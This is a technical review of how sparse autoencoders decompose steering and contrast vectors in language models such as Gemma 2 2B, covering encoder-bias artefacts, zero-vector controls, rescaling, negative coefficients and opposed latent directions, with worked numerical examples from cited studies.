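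Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43% of the true directions, but the other three found only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all directions were equally common, TopK found almost all of them, while a BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

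Some SAEs were trained on real activations with decoder directions that had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for ordinary SAEs, and scored nearly as well on interpretability. The constraint is looser than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that value. The synthetic result is harder to dismiss. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) argues more generally that a score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

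Accuracy also does not predict how useful the latents are for explaining behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B on copying, subject–verb agreement and indirect object identification. Unexplained variance was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of how badly combinations of latents accounted for the model's behaviour.

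### High error does not make a vector unusual

SAEs leave substantial error even on the activations they are meant to decompose. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations. They found that the error was partly predictable from the activation, which random noise would not be. A linear function of the activation predicted 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length for most of the SAEs tested, and a linear map predicted between 15 and 72% of the error vector itself. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

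Part of the predictable error seems to come from features the SAE hasn't yet learned, since this error shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers, the unpredictable error stays roughly constant as latents are added at fixed L0. New SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the unpredictable error, and 54% when trained on the predictable error. The encoder isn't the main cause of the error, since a slower search over the same dictionary, with the same number of active latents, reduced total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%.

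Averaging over a hundred prompts mostly cancels the random part of the SAE's reconstruction error, but the linearly predictable part remains. If the SAE never learned a direction, that direction will be missing from the reconstruction of the pooled vector, just as it was missing from the reconstructions of the individual activations. High error on a pooled vector is therefore evidence that averaging caused it only if it exceeds the error on those activations.

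### Gurnee's result and the choice of random direction

The size of the reconstruction error may also understate its effect on the model's predictions. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when he altered the activation at only one token. Many reconstructions did no more harm than a random change, but others did far more.

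One early reply was that a good SAE might produce this result, because a random change spreads thinly over thousands of directions that the model barely uses, whereas an SAE's error concentrates on a few that the model does use. Others doubted the comparison, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others and a uniformly random direction doesn't reflect that.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the second objection. They reproduced Gurnee's gap, then replaced his random direction with either the difference between two random vectors that shared the covariance of real activations or the difference between two unrelated real activations. This closed most of the gap. At layer 6 the SAE error and the new baseline had nearly the same effect, though the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues say the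 gap disappeared, which is a little strong given that variation.

The same work corrected an earlier finding by Heimersheim and Mendel that GPT-2 reacts sooner to a push towards another real activation than to a push towards a random one. Both pushes subtracted the original activation, and that subtraction accounted for much of the effect. When Lee and Heimersheim removed it, real and covariance-matched differences behaved almost alike.

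The difference between two unrelated activations is a contrast vector with one prompt on each side that isn't meant to represent a concept. For a stricter control, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, averaged 30 such random differences and compared the result with ordinary contrast vectors built from at least 30 matched pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

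The test rotates a real activation towards a direction and records the angle at which the model's later activations change by more than a set amount. It repeats this for mixtures of two directions and fits an exponent p. After adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, p is 2 if the model's response depends only on the size of the change. A larger p means that mixtures need a larger change than single directions do to reach the threshold. In Gemma 2 9B, p averaged 2.42 for contrast vectors, 2.28 for the most active SAE decoder directions and 2.05 for the random differences. For contrast vectors, p was also above 2 in five other models.

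So the model responds differently to a real contrast vector than to a meaningless difference of averages, which is evidence that the direction matters in the model's computation. We can infer little about the encoder from this, because the experiment moves real activations towards v and never runs v through an SAE.

### Tests on synthetic vectors

Another way to learn what makes an activation ordinary is to build synthetic ones and test which of them the model processes normally. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built theirs from a dictionary's latents in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They encoded a real activation, replaced its active latents with others at the same values, and decoded the result. In the simplest version, they chose the replacements at random. In the second, they matched how often each latent fires, and in the third they also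 matched the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others.

They then pushed real activations in GPT-2 small towards each kind of target and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. For each kind of target, the table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these steps and the one for pushes towards real activations. A value of zero would mean that the two distributions were identical.

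| Target of the push | Steps of fixed length | Steps scaled to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vector with matching mean and covariance | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Latents chosen at random | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for frequency and cosine | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, the most careful imitation is easily the best, and Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that an activation is more than a bag of latents. Much of that advantage arises because the careful imitations lie closer to the starting activation. When the steps are scaled, imitations made from randomly chosen latents do slightly better than the most careful one.

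Their second experiment gives stronger support for the conclusion. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the final layer. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that GPT-2's predictions barely changed until they rotated a real activation by about 40 degrees, while random activations had no such margin. The careful imitations had plateaus no better than those of Gaussian vectors, and the frequency-matched ones had worse plateaus. Ordinary SAE reconstruction error contributed little to the difference. All of these imitations are sums of dictionary directions with non-negative coefficients, so a vector can fit the dictionary exactly and still not behave like a real activation in the model.

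Larger models show the same separation with other kinds of imitation activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) imitated the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using random directions with realistic lengths, vectors made by shuffling each coordinate among real activations, and Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance. They ran natural and imitation activations through a few layers and divided each vector's final length by its initial length. Natural activations grew modestly, while shuffled and Gaussian vectors often shrank. The random directions fell entirely outside the low-growth region around natural activations.

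A cutoff on growth separated natural from Gaussian vectors with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo, each at its best layer. AUROC is the chance that the measure ranks a random natural vector and a random Gaussian one in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Gaussian vectors have the same average Mahalanobis distance as real activations, so a cutoff on that distance would have failed to detect nearly all of this difference.

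After more layers, the synthetic vectors began to grow at the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as the model correcting them. An SAE encodes the vector at one layer, before later layers can correct it. A pooled vector may work well when inserted into a model because later layers correct it, so its success is not evidence that the SAE can decompose it.

### Controls

The zero vector is the simplest control. The encoder bias alone produces its code, so a latent with about the same value for the zero vector and a contrast vector does not provide information about the contrast. Mayne and colleagues found that the two vectors had almost identical codes in Gemma 2. For a pooled vector, the matching control is μ, because averaging keeps the default component. A latent with the same value for μ and a task vector is not specific to the task.

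A shuffled-label contrast vector is computed from the same prompts, but with each pair's members assigned to sides at random. Repeating the shuffle many times shows which latents appear when there is no concept to find, because of either sampling noise or the missing default component. The shuffled vectors are shorter, so they need rescaling before they are compared with the properly labelled vector. For example, if single differences are four times as long as the true gap, a hundred shuffled pairs give a vector about 0.4 times as long as the gap, while the proper labels give one about 1.07 times as long. Shuffling cannot reveal a confound that follows the labels, such as one side containing more prompts about computers, because it scrambles the confound along with the concept.

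Comparing the contrast vector with a random vector of the same length tests whether length alone explains the result. If both give the same L0, error and cosine, those numbers provide no information about the contrast vector's direction. Lee and Heimersheim's results are a reason to draw the random vector with the covariance of real activations, since a uniformly random direction is too weak a baseline.

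Held-out real activations provide a baseline for the SAE's ordinary error, so that it isn't mistaken for an effect of averaging. General text is not enough, because an SAE trained on web pages might reconstruct activations at the answer letters in Contrastive Activation Addition badly in every prompt. The most informative comparison is with the individual activations that went into the average. If the SAE reconstructs those well but the average badly, the averaging or subtraction caused the error. If it reconstructs both badly, there was already a problem with the prompts or the dictionary.

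## The encoder bias and the missing default component

In a 2024 workshop paper, Mayne and colleagues ran the zero-vector control on a real steering vector and found that the SAE returned nearly the same leading latents for it as for the zero vector. This is direct evidence that an SAE's decomposition of a contrast vector can be misleading, but it comes from a single SAE, and some of the numbers support a weaker conclusion than the paper's.

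### The zero-vector test

Mayne and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They built the contrast vector from 290 pairs of corrigibility prompts and used another 50 pairs to measure how well it steered. To choose a layer, they added each layer's vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded how strongly the model preferred the corrigible answer letter over the other, and fitted a line to each layer's results. They chose layer 14, where the line was steepest.

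*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The layer 14 SAE in the earlier example comes from this collection. It has 16,384 latents and uses JumpReLU, with thresholds between 1.12 and 9.86.

Mayne and colleagues also built contrast vectors for six other behaviours. Like the corrigibility vector, all six were far shorter than the model's activations on The Pile, a large public collection of text.

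The zero vector's code comes from the encoder bias alone. For each vector, the table gives the two largest latents, which were always the same, and the largest latent outside the zero vector's top five.

| Vector | Latent 4888 | Latent 15603 | Largest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 89.06 | 35.94 | |
| Corrigibility | 95.04 | 36.34 | 22.64 (latent 12695) |
| Sycophancy | 90.90 | 36.69 | none in top five |
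| Coordinating with other AIs | 90.59 | 34.35 | 12.24 (latent 9956) |
| Hallucination | 81.73 | 32.63 | 12.27 (latent 8841) |
| Myopic reward | 99.70 | 41.11 | 28.95 (latent 4107) |
| Refusal | 101.77 | 41.35 | 16.05 (latent 7655) |
| Survival instinct | 91.37 | 36.46 | none in top five |

The paper's conclusion that the decomposition "only reflects the encoder bias" is right about the top two latents but too strong for the rest of the list. JumpReLU leaves any value above the threshold unchanged, so subtracting the zero vector's value from the steering vector's value gives the steering vector's contribution. For latent 4888, the corrigibility steering vector contributed 5.98 of the total value of 95.04.

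Latent 12695, by contrast, is not among the zero vector's top five latents. The fifth-largest value there was 10.74, which is above every threshold in the SAE, so any latent outside the top five has a bias of at most 10.74. The corrigibility vector therefore contributed at least 11.90 of latent 12695's 22.64. By the same reasoning, the myopic-reward vector contributed at least 18.21 of latent 4107's 28.95. The codes do contain information about the vectors, but their top two latents are irrelevant.

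Subtracting the zero vector's values would be an easy correction, and it would put latent 12695 above latent 4888 for corrigibility. This leaves the dot product of the vector with each latent's encoder row, which measures how far the vector moves that latent's input. It doesn't show that the latent is one of the vector's parts, because the rows for unrelated latents can also overlap with the vector.

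### Why latent 4888 has such a large bias

Latent 4888, which has an encoder bias of 86.20, behaves like latent D in the toy autoencoder. On random text from The Pile, the dot product of its encoder row with the activation is strongly negative on average, and the bias brings the total close to zero, so the latent can respond to differences between texts. Subtraction removes that negative input but leaves the bias, which explains why the same latents rank highest for seven unrelated behaviours.

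The gradual bias learning that Simon and colleagues describe could produce such a latent.

The default component may not cancel exactly in a contrast vector. Compared with their values for the zero vector, latents 4888 and 15603 are 14% and 15% higher for the refusal vector, and 8% and 9% lower for the hallucination vector. Near-equal percentages would be expected if the two sets of prompts contained slightly different amounts of the default component. But the zero vector's third latent, 7589, moves in the opposite direction in both cases, so some of these shifts probably come from the content of the prompts.

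Latents that fire on most text can also carry some of the default component. In a GPT-2 XL experiment reported in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda encoded a prompt about constantly talking about weddings and its negation. Latents that fired on most tokens almost cancelled between the two prompts. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of such frequently active latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no frequently active latents, which suggests that these latents reflect something in the model's activations rather than an accident of training.

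The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. By the paper's encoder equation, the zero vector should give latent 4888 a value equal to its bias, but the paper reports a value of 89.06 and a bias of 86.20. JumpReLU cannot account for the difference, and the paper does not explain it.

One possible cause is how Gemma Scope handles the decoder constant b_dec. During training, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted b_dec from each activation before encoding it. After training, they folded that subtraction into the encoder bias so that users would not have to do it. Software that subtracted b_dec again would shift all of a latent's values by the same amount. This is a guess, but it could be checked by running a vector of zeros through the released weights with and without the extra subtraction. The contributions calculated above would not change, because a constant shift cancels when one value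 is subtracted from another.

### What the correct code for a zero vector would be

Mayne and colleagues write that the true coefficients for the zero vector should all be zero. This holds only if the decoder has no bias term. The decoder they describe has one, b_dec, so when every coefficient is zero it outputs b_dec rather than the zero vector.

If b_dec contains much of the default component, the SAE has to cancel it to reconstruct a vector of zeros, and a latent pointing against the default component could do that. Latent 4888 would then be a reasonable part of the code for a point in activation space where the default component is absent. The mistake would be treating a displacement as a position in that space.

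The paper does not report the length of the SAE's reconstruction of the zero vector, which would help to decide between these explanations. A reconstruction close to zero would mean that latent 4888 was cancelling b_dec, and a long one would mean that the encoder had failed. If subtracting b_dec a second time caused the inconsistency in the numbers, the dot product of latent 4888's encoder row with b_dec would be only −2.86, which would make the cancellation less likely.

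The code is a poor basis for a steering vector. Decoder directions in Gemma Scope have length one, so a researcher who rebuilds the corrigibility vector from the code without the decoder bias, b_dec, gets a vector with 95.04 units of latent 4888's direction. Leaving out b_dec would also remove whatever was balancing that latent.

### What rescaling changes

Mayne and colleagues say that lengthening the steering vector to match a typical activation does not solve the problem. As evidence, they show a plot in which the rescaled corrigibility vector still lies far from real activations along latent 4888's direction. They do not list the latents that the rescaled vector activates, but the published values are enough to work out several of them. When the vector is multiplied by c, each latent's input equals its input for the zero vector plus c times the original vector's contribution.

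| Latent | Original vector | Ten times longer | Twenty times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 148.9 | 208.7 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 39.9 | 43.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 10.7 | 1.6 or off |
| 12695 | 22.6 | at least 129.7 | at least 248.7 |

Scaling up the vector reduces the influence of the bias, which weakens the objection that the bias outweighs the vector. The bias supplies 94% of latent 4888's value for the original vector, 60% at ten times the length and 43% at twenty times. Latent 12695 overtakes latent 4888 once the vector is about 13 times its original length, or sooner if latent 12695's bias is well below 10.74.

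Lengthening the vector does not fix the missing default component. Latent 4888 should be near zero, and lengthening the corrigibility vector moves it further away. The hallucination vector contributes negative amounts to both leading latents, so making it about 12 times longer would switch them both off. That would look like a fix, but it would happen only because those two dot products are negative, and it would not restore anything that subtraction had removed.

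Rescaling a vector also changes which latents pass their thresholds. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. If an encoder row has length one, a vector of length 10 gives an unrelated latent an input of about 0.2, which is below every threshold in the SAE. At length 100 the input is about 2, which exceeds the lowest thresholds, and at length 1,000 it is about 21, which exceeds them all. As the length grows further, every latent with a positive dot product eventually fires. For a random direction, that is about half the dictionary, or 8,000 latents, compared with the usual 173.

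A useful scale would have to be large enough to outweigh the biases and small enough for the thresholds to keep working. Such a scale may not exist for a given vector. Scaling also amplifies sampling noise, so a difference between two arbitrary sets of prompts can produce a code that looks as substantial as one for a real behaviour.

### Adding the mean activation back

A better-targeted fix is to encode μ + v, where μ is the mean activation on general text and v is the contrast vector. Each latent's input is then its input for μ plus the vector's contribution. In the corrigibility case, latent 4888's input is roughly 0 + 5.98, so it stays off or fires weakly, depending on where its threshold lies between 1.12 and 9.86. Mayne and colleagues do not test this fix.

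Some latents may fire on the mean itself, so the code for μ + v still has to be compared with the code for μ alone. Even with μ added, a latent that is relevant to v can stay off. For example, if a latent has an input of −5 at the mean and a threshold of 3, a vector that contributes 6 raises the input only to 1, which is still below the threshold.

Scaling the vector before adding the mean would help with this. If μ has length 80 and v has length 10 at right angles to it, μ + 6v has length 100, the same as a typical activation in the running example. A multiplier of 6 would also raise that latent's input from −5 to 31. The result still isn't an ordinary activation, because its whole deviation from the mean, 60 units, is in a single direction, while real activations differ from the mean in many directions at once. A researcher would want to try several multipliers and give little weight to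 latents that appear at only one.

The choice of mean also matters. The corrigibility vector comes from an instruction-tuned model's activations at the answer letter of a multiple-choice question. The average over The Pile contains the component common to all text but not whatever is specific to that format. The average over the negative prompts would contain both, but adding v to it gives exactly the average over the positive prompts. The comparison is then between two averaged vectors, in which features found in only a few prompts may be too weak to fire.

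It would also be sensible to leave beginning-of-sequence tokens out of the mean, because Lieberum and colleagues left them out of the SAE's training data.

As in the toy example, latents that the vector pushes downwards still have a value of zero after the mean is back.

### Would a different SAE behave differently?

Many SAEs subtract b_dec from the input before encoding it, and one might hope that this would deal with the default component. It doesn't. Leaving aside a rescaling constant, the encoder's input to its latents during Gemma Scope's training was

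W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc a + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

The bracket on the right is the encoder bias in the released SAE. A vector of zeros gives the same result in both forms, so the zero-vector problem arose in an SAE that already had this design. Subtracting b_dec is right for an activation, which contains the default component, but a contrast vector already lacks it, so the subtraction removes it a second time.

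Simon and colleagues subtract the mean activation μ from every input a before training, so the SAE receives a − μ. In the protein model ESM3, this cut the share of latents that were dead at initialisation from 83% to almost none. A contrast vector v is the difference between two activations, so μ has already cancelled out and a researcher can feed v directly into an SAE trained this way. This is equivalent to giving an uncentred SAE μ + v. But if the software centres every input automatically, the SAE receives v − μ and the problem comes back. Simon and colleagues note that earlier SAE work used centring inconsistently, so users need to check how their SAE handles it.

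Models with a smaller mean should have fewer latents like 4888, but probably still have some. In a model with 768 dimensions and equal variance in every direction, the spread of the activations along any one direction is about 1/28 of their overall spread. If the mean is half as long as the overall spread, a latent pointing directly against the mean would still need a bias about 14 times the spread along its own direction to offset the mean. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so this figure is only a rough guide.

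SAEs also differ in how they scale their inputs. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations by one fixed number, so a short vector stayed short relative to the others. If an SAE instead rescaled each input to length one, the length of the contrast vector would not matter. This automatic rescaling would have the same drawbacks as rescaling elsewhere, and it would make the zero-vector test impossible, because a vector of zeros cannot be rescaled to length one.

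The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* argues that ordinary SAEs work poorly on input vectors of varying length, and it proposes squashing each latent's value into the range from 0 to 1. Applying that function to the corrigibility code would put latents 4888, 15603 and 12695 all at almost exactly 1. The misleading latents would remain, and their sizes would no longer help to tell them apart.

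A TopK SAE would activate the k latents with the largest inputs, even when those inputs come from the bias. For a vector of zeros, it would activate the latents with the largest positive biases. For a short contrast vector, those same latents might displace relevant ones. TopK should tolerate rescaling better than JumpReLU because stray inputs cannot activate more than k latents, but the missing default component would be no less of a problem than with JumpReLU.

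An SAE trained on differences between activations, as in Hiramatsu and colleagues, avoids the mismatch. It still has an encoder bias, but its training data has no large default component for that bias to offset.

### How far the result generalises

The experiments cover one model, one layer and one SAE. The seven behaviours show that the result is not peculiar to corrigibility, but they add limited breadth because every vector came from the same kind of multiple-choice prompt and passed through the same encoder bias. The result may still be peculiar to this SAE.

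The SAE was also trained on the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B, while the steering vectors came from the instruction-tuned version. This mismatch could have altered the vectors' codes, but it cannot explain the zero vector's code, which depends only on the SAE. Gemma Scope includes SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned 9B model at three layers, so repeating the experiment at that size could directly compare SAEs trained on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

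No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on an SAE collection from 2025 or 2026, though the tools for one exist. Neuronpedia (2026), a site for browsing SAE latents, describes Gemma Scope 2, which covers every size of Gemma 3 in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The zero-vector half of the experiment would not require running a language model. A researcher could compare each latent's encoder bias with its threshold across a whole collection and count how many latents fire on a zero vector.

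Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B that keeps 50 latents per token, provides a comparison with TopK. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the decoder directions it examined in Llama Scope have lengths from 0.87 to 2.14, whereas those in Gemma Scope all have length one. The same latent value can therefore add more than twice as much to one reconstruction as to another, so a comparison between the two collections should multiply each value by the length of its decoder direction.

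## Negative coefficients and opposed dictionary directions

An SAE would still miss part of a contrast vector even if the vector had a normal length and a normal default component. The vector reflects both what the positive prompts have more of and what they have less of, but an SAE can represent only what they have more of, because its coefficients can't be negative. Mayne and colleagues call this the more fundamental of the two problems they found.

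### Where the negative entries come from

The code for a contrast vector is the difference between two averaged codes. Neither average has negative entries, but the difference has one for every latent that is more active on the negative prompts. This is hard to avoid when each set of prompts has content the other lacks. In the corrigibility questions, the positive answer consents to a change and the negative answer refuses it, so any latent for refusing should get a negative entry.

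With that entry set to zero, the dictionary may still be able to reconstruct the vector using other latents. If 16,384 directions were chosen at random in 2,304 dimensions, non-negative combinations of them could almost certainly produce any vector. But a non-negative code can subtract one direction only by adding others that together point the opposite way, and those latents may be unrelated to either set of prompts.

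The size of the negative entries depends on the comparison set, because an entry cannot fall further below zero than the latent's average value on that set. If a latent fires at 10 on every comparison prompt, its entry can be as low as −10. If the comparison set is general text and the latent fires at 10 on only 1% of tokens, its entry can be no lower than −0.1. Subtracting a general mean, as Jorgensen and colleagues do, should therefore give many small negative entries, with large ones only for latents that fire on much of ordinary text.

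### How many entries are negative

To estimate how common negative entries are, Mayne and colleagues encoded the positive and negative activations separately. Of the latents that fired on either side of the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative side. The researchers then took the difference between the two codes for each pair, averaged the differences over the dataset, and selected the 100 latents with the largest average differences in absolute value. The number of those latents with negative averages ranged from 44 for survival instinct to 58 for corrigibility, with a mean of about 52 across the seven behaviours.

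This experiment applied the SAE only to real activations, so the missing default component cannot explain the result. If these differences roughly reflect what the vectors contain, an SAE applied directly to any of the seven vectors would have to set about half of the largest entries to zero.

These counts provide little information about the behaviours, though. Swapping the labels would turn corrigibility's 58 into 42, and assigning them at random would give about 50 on average. If each sign were an independent coin flip, the count would have a standard deviation of 5. All seven counts are within two standard deviations of 50, so a meaningless contrast would probably give similar counts.

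The 51.2% figure also gives equal weight to a latent that is barely stronger on the negative side and one that fires only there. Neither statistic measures how much the negative entries contribute to steering. Mayne and colleagues conclude that all seven vectors work partly by pushing against latent directions, but they did not test this by steering with the positive and negative entries separately. They acknowledge that the averaged differences are not a ground-truth decomposition.

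### Latents 14004 and 3517

Zeroing a negative entry can also make an unrelated latent fire. In an example Mayne and colleagues give from the corrigibility vector, latent 14004 fires strongly on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector points against its direction and the SAE gives it a value of 0.00. Latent 3517 rarely fires on either set. But the two latents have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so the vector also points towards 3517 and makes it fire.

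Suppose both directions have length one and the vector is exactly −1 times the direction of 14004. Its projection on the direction of 3517 is then +0.82. The best reconstruction using 3517 alone is 0.82 times that direction, which accounts for 0.82², or about 67%, of the vector's squared length. The code omits the correct latent, 14004, and instead includes 3517, which was inactive on nearly all the prompts that produced the vector.

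A reconstruction check might not catch this mistake. SAEs often leave 20 to 30% of the variance of real activations unexplained, so 33% would not look alarming, and a few more latents could reduce that figure further. The actual activation of latent 3517 also depends on its encoder row, bias and threshold, so this calculation explains why the latent is pushed upwards but not how strongly it fires.

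### Why dictionaries contain opposed directions

Many of the most frequently active latents have a counterpart that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. They compare each latent with every other latent in the dictionary, multiply the cosine between the two encoder rows by the cosine between the two decoder directions, and keep the largest product. Two latents that are nearly opposite in both encoder and decoder score close to 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9, in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. If latents 14004 and 3517 have a cosine of −0.82 in both encoder and decoder, they score 0.67, so they are less closely opposed.

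In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) attributes the pairs to non-negativity. He works out the best SAE for data that vary along a single line. With a weak sparsity penalty, the best decoder constant is the median of the data. If more than half the data share the minimum value, the median is that minimum, so all other data lie on one side of it and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are data on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, but never a third. This also fits the observation that dense latents do not fire on more than half of tokens, since each one covers only one side of the median.

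Non-negativity does less harm when two latents have nearly opposite directions, because adding one direction is almost the same as subtracting the other. Suppose latents A and B point in exactly opposite directions, A averages 3 on the positive prompts, and B averages 2 on the negative prompts. The difference of the codes is +3 for A and −2 for B, or 5 units in A's direction. A non-negative code can reconstruct this perfectly with A at 5 and B at 0. Non-negativity should do more harm for latents without a close opposite, which include most of those that fire rarely.

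### Opposed directions need not have opposed meanings

Replacing "less B" with "more A" is harmless only if A and B are opposite ends of one scale. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 pairs of nearly opposed latents from ordinary non-negative SAEs for Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They showed two language models, acting as judges, unlabeled passages on which each latent fired. The judges classified 63% of these pairs as unrelated, compared with 65% of random pairs, and rarely found an opposition they could name.

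The judges agreed with each other only moderately, and when both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, they recognised a relationship only 75% of the time. Some latents may also have been too hard to interpret for anyone to name an opposite.

An intervention on the same pairs doesn't depend on naming the latents. If two latents are ends of one scale, opposite pushes along them should change the model's next-token predictions in opposite ways. Instead, the changes were positively correlated, at 0.38 to 0.71. Opposite pushes along random directions gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.49, because both pushes mostly made the predictions worse. So "more 3517" and "less 14004" could well be different claims about what a vector does, even though the two directions are nearly opposed.

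Some pairs may not have fixed meanings. Sun and colleagues describe a pair at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents 7541 and 2009, that separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model towards each latent and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. The judge rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 71% when they came from other documents. If a contrast vector has a large component along such a pair, a researcher could not say what either sign of the coefficient means without knowing the document.

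### Allowing negative coefficients leaves several answers

Letting an existing SAE's latents take negative values is not enough by itself to decompose the vector correctly. In the toy autoencoder, this would change the dog latent from 0 to −5, when the correct value is −3, and leave latent D at 10 because the encoder bias is still there.

A researcher could instead discard the encoder and look for the signed combination of decoder directions that fits best. If some directions are nearly opposed, several combinations fit about equally well. For example, a vector might be exactly −1 times one direction. The table shows the share of its squared length that is still explained after half or all of that coefficient is moved to a second direction, with the second coefficient chosen to give the best fit.

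| Cosine between the two directions | Half moved | All moved |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 81% | 25% |
| −0.82 | 92% | 67% |
| −0.95 | 98% | 90% |
| −1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Coefficients of −0.5 on feature 14004 and +0.41 on feature 3517 explain 92% of the vector, while the original coefficients of −1 and 0 explain all of it. Because the vector contains sampling noise and the dictionary has gaps, this 8-point difference is only weak evidence for the original coefficients.

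Non-negativity helps settle such cases. For the exact pair above, the codes (5, 0), (3, −2) and (0, −5) all reconstruct the same vector, and the absolute values in each add up to 5, so a penalty on that sum does not favor any of them. If negative values are forbidden, only (5, 0) remains of the three. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ₁-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) finds a related advantage in a simpler setting, where the dictionary has no more directions than dimensions. There, training can recover the true dictionary under looser conditions when the coefficients are non-negative. Removing the constraint allows more wrong codes along with the correct one.

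### SAEs trained with signed latents

An SAE can also be trained with signed latents from the start. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each correspond to one step of a standard sparse-coding method, with a sparsity penalty and a separate rule against negative values. The AbsTopK method drops that rule and keeps the k values that are largest in magnitude. Given the values 5, 2, 0.5 and −3 with k = 2, TopK returns 5, 2, 0 and 0, while AbsTopK returns 5, 0, 0 and −3. One AbsTopK latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

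They also compared steering with these SAEs to steering with a contrast vector. At layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, the AbsTopK SAE scored 71.7 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and 51.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The contrast vector scored 72.0 and 50.8, and a JumpReLU SAE scored 69.8 and 48.2. Signed latents can therefore steer about as well as a contrast vector, but this does not show that a signed SAE could decompose one. The encoder bias would still distort the code, and a large negative bias, which ReLU would hide, could appear as a large negative latent.

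Signed latents can also combine features that a non-negative SAE keeps separate. Wieciech and colleagues calculate how much is lost when two equally common features that never occur together share one latent. If the cosine c between their directions is zero or less, the shared direction loses (1 + c)/2 of the squared length on average. The loss ranges from zero for perfectly opposed features to half for perpendicular ones. At a cosine of −0.82 it is 9%, so a signed SAE short of latents might well merge 14004 and 3517. The researcher would then have only one coefficient, and would still have to decide whether a negative value meant less of one feature or more of the other.

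Their audit suggests that such mergers are common. The judges found a clear opposition in only 2 of the 135 signed latents on which they agreed, and classified 64% as unrelated features sharing a direction. Yet pushing a signed latent up and down changed the model's predictions in roughly opposite ways, with an average correlation of −0.83, so a signed latent can steer predictions reliably even when its two directions have no identifiable meanings.

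### What could choose between decompositions

The codes of the original prompts are the clearest evidence for latents 14004 and 3517. Latent 14004 fires on the negative prompts and 3517 hardly fires on either set, so Mayne and colleagues consider a negative coefficient on 14004 the more natural reading. They suggest encoding the two sides before subtracting, which would build this evidence into the decomposition. However, these codes describe the prompts that produced the vector, and a latent can differ between the two sets without contributing to the vector's effect.

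**Sparsity** also favours 14004 in the simplified example, because one latent reconstructs the vector exactly. Sparsity is a less reliable criterion for a real contrast vector, whose code combines differences from many prompts and may not be sparse. The mathematical guarantees are weak too. *Data-Driven Variational Basis Learning Beyond Neural Networks* (2026) restates the standard result that a code is guaranteed to be the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active latents, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two dictionary directions. A pair at −0.82 makes that limit 1.11, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single latent.

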